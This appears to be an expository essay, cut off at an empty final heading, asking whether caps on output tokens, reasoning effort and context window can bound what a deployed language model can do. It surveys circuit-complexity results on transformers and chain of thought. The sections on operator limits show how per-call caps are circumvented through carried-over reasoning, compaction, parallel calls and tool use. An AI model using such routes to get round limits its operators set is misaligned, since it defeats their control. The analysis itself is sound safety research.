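# Limits on inference compute, context length and chain of thought as bounds on what a deployed AI model can do

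## What limits on tokens, effort and context restrict, and what a capability ceiling would require

A large language model is a computer program that reads and continues text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Running a trained model takes computation, called inference compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Whoever runs the model decides how much to use on a request. They can cap the number of tokens in the reply, reduce how much the model reasons before it answers, or restrict how much text it can take into account. Operators do this mostly to limit cost and delay, but it could also matter for safety. If a model limited to a few thousand tokens could not carry out some dangerous task, whatever anyone typed into it, an operator could rule that task out without having to understand or trust the model. Whether any limit works that way depends on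 how a model's computation is spread over its tokens.

### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they generate text. The network turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each position's vector with information from that position and the ones before it, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one new token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. To continue, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 forward passes.

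The network passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the token is, because its designers fix that number when they build it. A question about the capital of France goes through the same layers as a question about prime numbers. The model can, however, produce more tokens before it answers. These intermediate tokens, which it writes and then reads back, are its chain of thought. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a "reasoning model" as simply a model that outputs such step-by-step working before the answer.

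The loop has a compact formal description. Let $f$ be the function that takes a text and returns the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write $k$ rounds of generation on an input $x$ as

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x)\cdot f(f^k(x)),$$

where the dot means joining the new token to the end of the text. They treat the number of rounds as a resource like time or memory on an ordinary computer, which is what makes it possible to prove things about it.

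### More steps or more material

Five cups stand in a row, and each move on a written list rearranges them. The obvious method for finding where every cup ends up is to go down the list and note the new arrangement after each move. This is serial computation, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A model with a chain of thought can do this by writing one arrangement per move. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an abstract version of the puzzle as its main test case, and a chain that records the running result after each move solves it exactly.

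Without a chain of thought, the model has only its layers to work with. It can combine move 1 with move 2, move 3 with move 4 and so on in one layer, then combine the pairs into fours in the next. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this scheme for a simpler task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and it needs $\log_2 n$ layers for $n$ symbols. For the cups, that comes to 4 layers for 16 moves, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. The required depth grows slowly, but a given model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough sequence of moves will need more layers than the model has.

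Within one pass, each layer reads only from the layer below, so in a model with $L$ layers anything in the input goes through at most $L$ successive steps. Writing a token allows more steps, because the result from the top layer becomes part of the input to the next pass. A longer input only adds positions side by side, which, as He and colleagues put it in circuit terms, makes the computation wider and never deeper. A bigger context window (the most tokens a model can take into account at once) therefore gives the model more material to work on in parallel, while a longer chain of thought gives it more steps to work on that material. The two interact because the chain takes up room in the window.

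Some tasks seem to have no shortcut like the one for the cups. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, so extra processors speed up the work, but they help little with a hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, so a single figure for "compute" doesn't show how much sequential work a limit rules out.

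### Circuit depth and "as the input grows"

Theorists make this precise by modeling a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take in some bits and output one. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the longest sequence of operations that must happen one after another. Its size is the number of gates. Depth therefore measures serial work, and parallel work adds little to it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) observes that this matches transformers, which are good at parallel work and weak at serial work.

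Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Four classes come up again and again in work on transformers.

- TC0 holds the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that can count. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) Sorting a list of numbers is in TC0.
- L holds the problems solvable with very little working memory, an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to keep a few page numbers in mind but not to copy out the book. An example is whether a maze of two-way corridors connects the entrance to the exit.
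- P holds the problems solvable in polynomial time. Take a row of lamps where each lamp, at every tick, switches on or off according to its own state and that of its two neighbors. Is the middle lamp on after as many ticks as there are lamps? For some switching rules nobody knows a method that is much quicker than running every tick.
- PSPACE holds the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Rush Hour, the puzzle of sliding cars out of the way so that a red car can leave the board, is in PSPACE and among the hardest problems there, provided the board can be any size.

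Each class contains the one before it. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single forward pass of a transformer stays inside TC0. A long enough chain takes the model beyond TC0 if the larger classes are in fact larger, as most theorists believe. Theorists have proved that L is smaller than PSPACE, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Anthropic's proof of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, a major result of November 2026, did not change that. Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. So a claim such as "no transformer can work out the lamps without a chain" normally rests on an assumption that almost everyone accepts but nobody has proved.

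Rush Hour is hard in the sense of complexity theory only if the board can grow without limit. The commercial game has a 6×6 board, and its hardest starting position takes 51 moves. Because that board has a finite number of positions, a large enough lookup table solves them all, which makes the commercial game trivial in complexity theory. Results about transformers have the same form. A proof that constant depth is not enough shows that any given model fails from some input length onward, but it may not indicate what that length is. Real models have finite context windows; Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example. A list of cup moves that filled such a window would need 18 layers under the pairwise scheme, and large models have several dozen. The theory allows a model to use this scheme, though training may never lead to it.

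### What an operator can actually limit

A "call" is one request to a model and the reply to it. Some common limits apply to a single call, while others apply to everything someone does while working on a task.

| Limit | What it restricts | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call (a per-call cap) | Length of the chain and answer together | One call |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model tends to reason, with no exact number | One call |
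| Context window | Input, chain and answer in view at once | One call |
| Number of calls | How often a person or program may ask | Whole task |
| Total tokens (a total budget) | Every token across all calls and attempts | Whole task |
| Money | Total tokens, weighted by price | Whole task |
| Time | Length of any single chain, but not how many run side by side | Either |

Reasoning effort is the loosest of these limits. The GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 came in three sizes, each with roughly five or six effort settings, according to Raschka. The family also had an "Ultra" mode that split work among four subagents, which are separate runs of the model on parts of a job. A single user request can therefore start several chains of thought and involve many model calls.

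Users and software can also work around the limits on a single call. If a per-call cap stops a chain of thought halfway, the user can paste the unfinished working into a new call, and the serial computation continues because the model processes those tokens the same way whichever call produced them. When the text outgrows the context window, software can drop old passages or replace them with a summary that the model writes (compaction), and the model continues with an imperfect record of the task's beginning. Neither method gets around a total budget for the task, provided the operator can tell which calls belong to it.

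Limits on time and money affect serial and parallel work differently. A one-hour deadline limits the length of any one chain of thought, because the model generates its tokens one after another, but ten thousand copies of the model can work in parallel during that hour. A $100 budget limits total computation, but the user can spend it all on one very long chain.

### Drexler's bounded services

The idea that bounds on resources could make AI safer predates reasoning models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with open-ended goals. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each performing tasks for a client, and described services as typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example was translation, which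 takes in text, returns text and then ends. He had used similar words, "in bounded time with bounded resources", in an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). People often repeat the report's wording as if it were his definition of an AI service, as the forum page LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* does, but in the report it is closer to an aside about what services are usually like.

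Drexler expected most of the safety to come from how a system is designed, rather than from a cap on it while it runs. He did note that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries constrains what it can do. But he mainly argued that if developers penalize a system for the computation it uses while they optimize it for a task, the optimization removes abilities the task does not need, just as a car built for racing has no room for a busload of passengers. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path.

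A single general-purpose language model can translate, plan routes and write code, so run-time limits have to provide the restriction that Drexler assigned to the development process. He also did not claim that limiting each service would limit the whole system. He expected the services together to cover practically every task, including building new services, and he explicitly did not assert that any of the control measures he listed would be sufficient.

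### What would count as a ceiling

A limit on inference sets a principled capability ceiling only if it keeps some level of performance out of reach for every prompt and every way of using the model that the limit allows. This must hold at the sizes at which people use models, and it must continue to hold as models improve.

A capability ceiling must hold for every prompt and every use, which is hard to establish by experiment. If a model fails when an experimenter caps its tokens, the result covers only the prompts and tools tested, and someone else may find better ones. An argument about all possible uses at once could meet the condition, and He et al. offer one. They define a task's one-pass ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it, and show that no transformer can beat that ceiling in a constant number of forward passes, however it was trained. The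 guarantee no longer holds if the number of passes can grow with the size of the problem, as it can in ordinary use of chain of thought or repeated calls.

Size is where many theorems lose their grip on practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) takes up a bound by Chen and colleagues which, unusually, needs no unproved assumption. It covers a task in which the model must apply a series of functions one after another. A transformer with $L$ layers cannot do this for $L$ functions if

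$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism in a layer), $d$ their dimension, $p$ the numerical precision in bits and $n$ the prompt length. Put in 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits and the left side is 65,536. For a model of only two layers, the condition then holds once the prompt reaches $2^{4096}$ tokens. Benchmark prompts run from a few hundred tokens to a few thousand. The theorem is true and interesting, and it puts no limit on any such model that anyone could run.

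Worst-case results have a related weakness. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem can be inherently serial in general even when a parallel method solves most of the instances that come up in practice, or gets close enough to the right answer to be useful.

Better models may also do more within the same cap. If a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, a cap of 1,000 stops it from doing so in one call, but its successor may know more, waste fewer tokens and need only 800. A ceiling based on measurements therefore changes with each release, whereas a proof that every transformer needs at least a certain number of steps would also apply to the successor. A proof for fixed depth constrains successors less, because adding layers increases the input length at which failure must begin.

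Many limits that fail these conditions still have an effect that is easy to mistake for a ceiling. For example, a cap might cut the success rate on a task from 60% to 40%. If attempts are independent and the user can recognize a correct result, five attempts under the cap will produce at least one success about 92% of the time. The cap raises the average number of attempts per success from 1.7 to 2.5, which might deter some people, but the task is still achievable.

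## Proofs about how much reasoning a problem needs

If every move in the cup puzzle amounts to an even number of swaps, five cups allow 60 different moves, counting the one that changes nothing. These moves combine in the same way as the 60 rotations that leave a twelve-sided die filling the same space as before. Mathematicians call this structure the group A5. The word problem of A5 is to decide whether a list of $n$ rotations returns the die to its starting orientation. It is about the simplest task that seems to need step-by-step work. A person can solve it by performing the rotations on a die, and a model can solve it in $n$ tokens, as with the cups, by writing down the orientation after each rotation.

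The 24 rotations of a cube have a simpler structure than those of the twelve-sided die, and a constant-depth circuit with counting gates can find the result of any list of cube rotations. Nobody knows of such a circuit for the twelve-sided die, and most theorists believe none exists.

### Why one forward pass stays in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer answering in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that every value inside the network has at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant. That is enough bits to identify any position in the input (11 bits for 2,048 tokens), but not enough to store the whole input in one value.

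The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer, and its main trick is a lookup table. A value of $c \log n$ bits can take only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ different forms. A circuit can therefore have one AND gate for each form and one OR gate for each bit of the output. With a layer of NOT gates at the start, this makes a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size that computes any function of the value, however complicated. The circuit for one transformer layer then works like this:

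1. A lookup table computes the attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3).
2. The circuit adds up the scores belonging to each position. Counting gates can add $n$ numbers in a constant depth, $d_\oplus$.
3. Another lookup table divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at the position it refers to (depth 3).
4. The circuit adds up these weighted vectors (depth $d_\oplus$).
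5. A last lookup table combines the results of the attention heads with the position's old vector (depth 3).

All positions go through these steps at the same time. A layer therefore costs $9 + 2d_\oplus$, and a transformer of $d$ layers, with 3 more for reading in the tokens, has a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

The input length $n$ does not appear in this formula, which is why the whole pass lies in TC0.

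Each circuit handles only one input length, so the proof uses a separate circuit for every length $n$. If those circuits could differ arbitrarily, they could encode answers to questions no program can decide. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also show that one program, using very little memory, can print the right circuit for every length. This places a single pass inside L as well as TC0.

If the vector at one position holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, a table for it needs $2^{65,536}$ rows. The proof still holds because it requires only polynomial growth, but tables this large show that it implies little about short inputs.

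Higher numerical precision would not remove this limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. Real hardware is much less precise, since it uses 16 or 32 bits however long the prompt is and rounds after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer with a constant number of bits is weaker still, because one pass stays inside AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the counting gates.

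They track the running total in a long sum. Rounding never reverses the order of two totals, so if one total is at least as large as another, it stays that way when the same numbers are added to both. The total therefore cannot flip back and forth with each 1 in the input, as it would have to for a machine to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For precision that grows with the input, Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers but left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers rounded at every step.

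### Which limits rest on conjectures

AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which means telling whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is a special case of the die problem. If the die gets the same half-turn for every 1 and stays still for every 0, it ends in its starting position exactly when the number of 1s is even. So a transformer with constant precision cannot solve the die problem in one pass at every length, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

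If precision grows with the input, counting gates are available again and parity is easy. The argument that the die problem is hard then uses a class called NC1, which holds the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. Li and colleagues rely on a theorem Barrington proved in 1986 about rearrangements of five objects. It shows that constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements that cancels out exactly when the answer is yes. The theorem also holds if the list may use only the 60 moves of A5. A TC0 circuit for the die problem would therefore give a TC0 circuit for every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

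Almost nobody expects TC0 to equal NC1, but nobody has proved that they differ. Such a proof would also settle the open question of whether TC0 equals P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, 2026, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science, and none separates TC0 from NC1.

Conjectures of this kind sometimes turn out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that this had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The hypothesis concerned much harder problems than the die, so its failure is little evidence about TC0, but theorists had relied on it in much the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test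 the conjecture about TC0. If a transformer trained on a problem like the die then solved much harder instances perfectly, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

A few limits hold even at the higher precision without relying on any conjecture. A single pass can only solve problems in L, which is provably smaller than PSPACE, so no transformer can solve Rush Hour in one pass at every board size. The same goes for the general form of AI planning, which Merrill and Sabharwal list as out of reach. They also list solving systems of linear equations exactly, but that limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P.

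### What longer chains allow

The one-pass proof stops applying once the model can read its own output. In their later paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on an input of length $n$. They compare this with what a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine is a bare-bones model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. They prove that

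$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ hold the problems a Turing machine can solve in that many steps or with that many cells of tape, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof that $t$ tokens are enough to imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine uses the chain of thought as a log of those steps. Each token records the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To write the next token, the model has to know which symbol is under the head. It can find the head's position by adding up all the moves so far, then search the log for the most recent symbol written there.

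Attention can do both jobs, but it computes averages rather than sums, so cell 6 appears as 6/20 at one point in the log and as 6/35 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by rescaling both to the same vector, so that equal positions match. The construction also needs some idealized features, such as attention that puts all its weight on the best match and a slightly unusual form of normalization.

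Tracking the die's orientation requires only a small part of this machinery. The last token gives the current orientation, attention fetches the next rotation from the list, and a table of 60 × 60 entries gives the new orientation. After the last rotation, the model outputs the answer in one more token.

The upper bounds come from the reverse construction, in which a Turing machine simulates the transformer. To save memory, the machine stores only the chain. It computes each forward pass from scratch, which takes little space because a pass lies in L, then writes down the new token and erases its working. To save time, it keeps everything it computes. It then runs $n + t$ passes, each looking back over at most $n + t$ earlier positions, which gives the square in the time bound.

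| Tokens allowed on input of length $n$ | What some transformer can solve | The die problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems in L | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps, and nothing that takes more than about $n^2$ steps or $n$ cells of tape | Solvable |
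| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | Solvable |

Solving the row of lamps by brute force takes $n$ ticks for each of $n$ lamps, so it needs a chain of length around $n^2$ and belongs at the bottom of the table. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem for which a logarithmic chain would help, and Li and colleagues explain why it doesn't. A circuit can try every possible chain at once, checking in parallel that each token is the one the transformer would have produced at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit returns its answer. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^T$ chains of length $T$, which is polynomial in $n$ if $T$ is proportional to $\log n$. The circuit stays at constant depth, so the model can still solve only problems in TC0, which is why a model in the second row still can't solve the die problem.

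With longer chains, the number of candidates grows faster than any polynomial, and the previous method fails. Li and colleagues show that a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates with $T$ tokens, even at constant precision, by writing one gate's value per token. Their transformer stores the circuit's wiring in its positional encodings, so each input length needs its own transformer.

### The shortest chain for a given task

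The table leaves a gap between $\log n$ and $n$. A chain of $n$ tokens solves the die problem. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a chain of $\sqrt{n}$ tokens can't solve it in a simplified transformer where every attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

Where a head attends can depend on the entire input, so a long chain isn't proved necessary just because the answer depends on $n$ inputs and each head attends to only one. For example, a single head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by searching for a 0. Amiri and colleagues limit this dependence by fixing part of the input. They show that values can be chosen for a small fraction of the positions so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the positions still open. Fixing those few positions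 for every token in the chain then determines the entire chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input is still open. But the die's final orientation can't be determined while even one rotation is open, because changing that rotation changes the result. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The same argument covers parity. It also shows that for any task a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do, a hard-attention transformer needs either no chain of thought or one proportional to the input length. Amiri and colleagues also prove that the chain must grow at least linearly with input length for multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a network contains a path from one point to another.

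Hard attention is an idealization. Real attention spreads its weight over many positions, and some transformers that use it can in principle compute parity in one pass. One reason Amiri and colleagues give for the simplification is that many heads in real language models concentrate on a few positions.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different bottleneck, the flow of information. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the text in two. The right part receives $a$ bits computed from the left part alone, and can fetch up to $b$ individual tokens from the left. Computation on each side is otherwise unlimited, but the answer must be correct wherever the text is split. The lower bounds apply when a BAPO produces each token of the chain of thought and $a$ and $b$ stay constant as the input grows.

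They study three tasks:

- Majority: does a string of $n$ bits contain more 1s than 0s?
- Triplet matching: in a list of $n$ numbers, do two of them and the last one add up to a multiple of some given number?
- Reachability: in a network of $m$ one-way links, does a path lead from one given point to another?

Majority and triplet matching need chains whose length grows at least in proportion to $n$, and reachability needs one whose length grows at least in proportion to $m$. In the proof for majority, the left part of the input can contain more different numbers of 1s than the $2^a$ cases that $a$ bits can distinguish, so two left parts with different counts must produce the same message. For some right part, the two resulting inputs have different correct answers, but the model answers both the same way and gets one wrong. A chain could prevent this error by fetching more tokens. The proof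 therefore pads the input with decoy tokens that the model will fetch instead, with enough decoys to last through any chain much shorter than the input.

Explicit methods show that chains of about $n$ tokens are enough for triplet matching, $n \log n$ for majority and the square of the number of points for reachability. These results required restricting the BAPO model, which originally allowed unlimited computing power on either side of the cut. With that power, a BAPO could solve any yes-or-no problem by copying out its input, including problems that no computer can solve.

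A long input does not always need a long chain of thought. If each of $n$ boxes contains the number of another box and the task is to follow the trail for $k$ boxes, $k$ tokens are enough, however large $n$ is.

These models disagree about which tasks are hard. In the BAPO model, the die takes no chain at all, because the left part can send the orientation it has reached in six bits and the right part can finish the job. The model puts a price on moving information but none on doing things in order. Majority is the reverse case, since a single counting gate solves it but the count takes more and more bits to pass on. (It is also hard under hard attention, because fixing a tenth of the bits never decides a majority.)

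| Task | Constant-depth circuit with counting gates | Chain needed under hard attention (Amiri and colleagues) | Chain needed with constant bandwidth (Tomlinson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-sided die | None known | At least linear | None |
| Parity | Exists | At least linear | None |
| Majority | Exists | At least linear | At least linear |
| Reachability | None known | At least linear | At least linear |

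Reachability is hard by each of these measures, so it is the best candidate for a task that needs long chains of thought. Whether the other problems need them depends on which bottleneck limits actual models, which is an empirical question.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems had up to 101 items, with 250 yes-instances and 250 no-instances at each size. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other effort setting it was nearly perfect, and its reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems and still got about a quarter of the majority ones wrong. On three tasks that are easy in the BAPO model, token use was far lower and often leveled off.

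They also turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and asked it to reason in its reply within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words closed only part of the gap, but with 200 words the model was close to perfect on the largest triplet and reachability problems. The straight-line growth matches the theory's prediction, but the 200-word result suggests that the model normally reasons for much longer than it needs to.

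### Why running-time bounds rarely help

Tomlinson and colleagues describe how to convert existing lower bounds on the number of steps a problem requires into minimum lengths for a chain of thought. A forward pass over $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ operations. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least $T(n)$ steps, the chain cannot be much shorter than $T(n)/n^2$, because otherwise the transformer would solve the problem in fewer than $T(n)$ steps. A theorem from 1965 shows that $T(n)$ can be arbitrarily large, so some problems need chains of length $n^3$ or $n^{10}$.

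This gives almost nothing for problems that anyone cares about. Proven lower bounds for specific problems rarely exceed $n$, and dividing $n$ by $n^2$ leaves less than one token. Even a major advance does not change this. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. But the input has about $N = n^2$ numbers, so the bound is only $N^{1.125}$ in terms of input size, and dividing by $N^2$ again leaves less than one token.

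Stronger bounds can be proved by assuming P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a social network. Whether P = NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity). He noted that P ≠ NP could be true while existing software works well on the cases people want to solve. Similarly, a limit on chain length derived from P ≠ NP would leave open the possibility that short chains are enough for those cases.

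### What a cap rules out

If an operator caps every chain at $K$ tokens, the $K$ forward passes together form a circuit about $K$ times as deep as one pass. Since $K$ does not change with the input, the depth is still constant and the model is still in TC0, whether $K$ is a hundred or a hundred million. If TC0 differs from NC1, some list of rotations is too long for the capped model. In discussing methods for shortening a model's reasoning, Tomlinson and colleagues similarly point out that when the required chain grows with the input, any budget that does not depend on input size must eventually fail.

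A cap may not matter until the list is very long. For example, a cap of 1,000 tokens does not stop a suitable transformer of ordinary depth from solving a problem with a million rotations. The model can divide the list into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, combine the rotations in each block within a forward pass using the pairwise scheme, and write one token per block instead of one per rotation. Each pass then needs about 10 layers, compared with about 20 for the whole list with no chain.

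If an operator allows a few tokens of reasoning for every token of the prompt, the model can in theory solve the die problem, along with everything else a Turing machine can do in linear time. If the cap grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length, the model can solve nothing more than it could by answering at once. Products normally set a fixed cap, which counts as constant for a single call, but not when a user can carry the working over into as many calls as the problem needs.

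The theorems also assume that the model does all the computing itself, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that their formal model leaves out tool use. A model that can run code only has to write a short program that multiplies the rotations. The program's length does not depend on $n$, so if the program reads the list from a file, a cap of a few hundred tokens would be enough for a list of any length.

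### What training finds

A limit that holds for every possible transformer also holds for every trained one. The constructions show only that suitable weights exist and, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, don't guarantee that training will find them.

Some transformers can compute parity in one pass, yet in practice transformers trained on long strings fail to learn it. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's high sensitivity, meaning that changing any single bit of the input changes the answer. Even a slight change to weights that compute such a function raises the training loss sharply, and training rarely finds those weights. If the model writes out the running parity, each step depends on only a few tokens, and the weights can vary more before the loss rises.

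Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that contained only every $k$-th running parity. The models succeeded up to about $k = 3$. The theorem allows any fixed value of $k$, so these models needed longer chains than the theorem requires.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects, which is the cup puzzle without the restriction to even moves. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five. Models with more than a few layers learned the task when they could use a chain. Because a chain also provides extra training data, the researchers added a control in which models learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back. These models did worse than those with a chain, especially when they had few layers, which suggests that much of the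 benefit comes from the additional serial computation.

Large commercial models also fail to use methods available to them. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a majority problem one at a time, it often refused or gave a wrong total without counting step by step. It solved these problems almost perfectly with built-in reasoning on.

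## Proofs about how much context a problem needs

The transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof finds the symbol under the Turing machine's head by searching its log of all earlier steps. The whole log must fit in the context window, so a million steps need a window of a million tokens plus the input. A Turing machine often uses far less space because it overwrites cells it no longer needs. For example, counting to a trillion in binary takes at least a trillion steps but only 40 cells of tape.

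Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window only has to match the memory a computation uses, however long it runs. Let $\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)]$ hold the yes-or-no problems that a transformer of fixed size and fixed numerical precision can solve with a window proportional to $s(n)$, on inputs of length $n$. With $\mathsf{SPACE}$ as before, counting cells of tape up to a constant factor, the theorem is

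$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \quad \text{for } s(n) \ge n.$$

The condition $s(n) \ge n$ means that the input has to fit in the window. The window holds the latest $s(n)$ tokens, and once it is full, each new token displaces the oldest one. The chain of thought can have any length.

### The window as a queue

A Turing machine can simulate such a transformer with the same memory-saving method it uses for a transformer with a full chain of thought, except that it stores only the latest $s(n)$ tokens. It can discard older tokens because the transformer can't use them once they leave the window. Storing the tokens and computing the next one both take memory proportional to $s(n)$.

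For the opposite direction, Li and Wang use a Post machine, a simple model of a computer that Emil Post described in 1936. Its memory is a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it adds at the back.

A Post machine can simulate a Turing machine by keeping the tape in its queue as a loop. Say the queue holds A B C D and the head is on A. To write X and move right, the machine removes A and adds X to the back, which gives B C D X. To write X and move left, it must also move B and C to the back, which gives D X B C. With a million symbols in the queue, one move to the left takes almost a million steps. A Turing machine computation of $t$ steps in $s$ cells can therefore take the Post machine about $t \times s$ steps.

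A sliding window already works like this queue, since the oldest token drops out at one end and a new one joins at the other. Li and Wang's transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token stands for a tape symbol and the machine's current state. The positional encoding gives the oldest token in the window the highest attention score, so the head reads the symbol from that token. The state comes from the newest token, and the rest of the layer looks up the rule for that symbol and state and outputs the next token. A longer window requires changing only the positional encoding, so that the oldest token still gets the highest score at its new distance.

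### A limit on memory is not a limit on time

If the chain of thought's length is at most polynomial in the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. If the context window can grow polynomially and the chain of thought has no length limit, the model can solve every problem in PSPACE, including Rush Hour on a board of any size.

A search can save context by reusing its memory. Suppose the question is whether one position on a large board can lead to another within a trillion moves. The model can try every position as a possible halfway point, check the two halves one after the other, and keep halving until only single moves are left. At any time it needs to hold only about 40 positions, one for each halving, so the search would fit in a small context window even though it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

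Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams, which shows that any computation of $t$ steps can be redone, usually much more slowly, in memory proportional to $\sqrt{t \log t}$. A computation of a trillion steps can therefore be redone in about six million memory cells, ignoring constant factors.

Limits on memory, unlike most of the limits on short chains, do not depend on unproved conjectures. Theorists have known since the 1960s that more memory makes more problems solvable, so some problems can be solved with a window proportional to $n^2$ but not with one proportional to $n$. However, the proof uses artificial problems, so it gives little information about tasks people care about.

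The theorem also depends on what happens when the window fills up. If the software lets old tokens slide out so that the model can continue, the window limits only the model's memory. If the software stops the model instead, the window also limits the length of the chain, and the results about short chains apply.

Continuing can be expensive. In Li and Wang's construction, a million-step computation that uses a million cells could take a trillion tokens, which is more than 300 years of output at 100 tokens per second. They asked whether this cost was necessary, and mostly answered the question themselves. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), they replace the single queue with several queues of increasing length. The symbols near the head stay in the short ones, so the machine rarely has to turn the long ones. The extra factor falls from $s$ to

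$$s^{6k/K},$$

where $k$ is the number of tapes the Turing machine has and $K$ is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. Li and Wang put $K$ between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern language models. With two tapes and $K = 6{,}000$, the exponent is 0.002, and a factor of a million shrinks to about 1.03 (again ignoring constants). So the long detour was mostly a feature of the first proof.

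### Erasing finished steps

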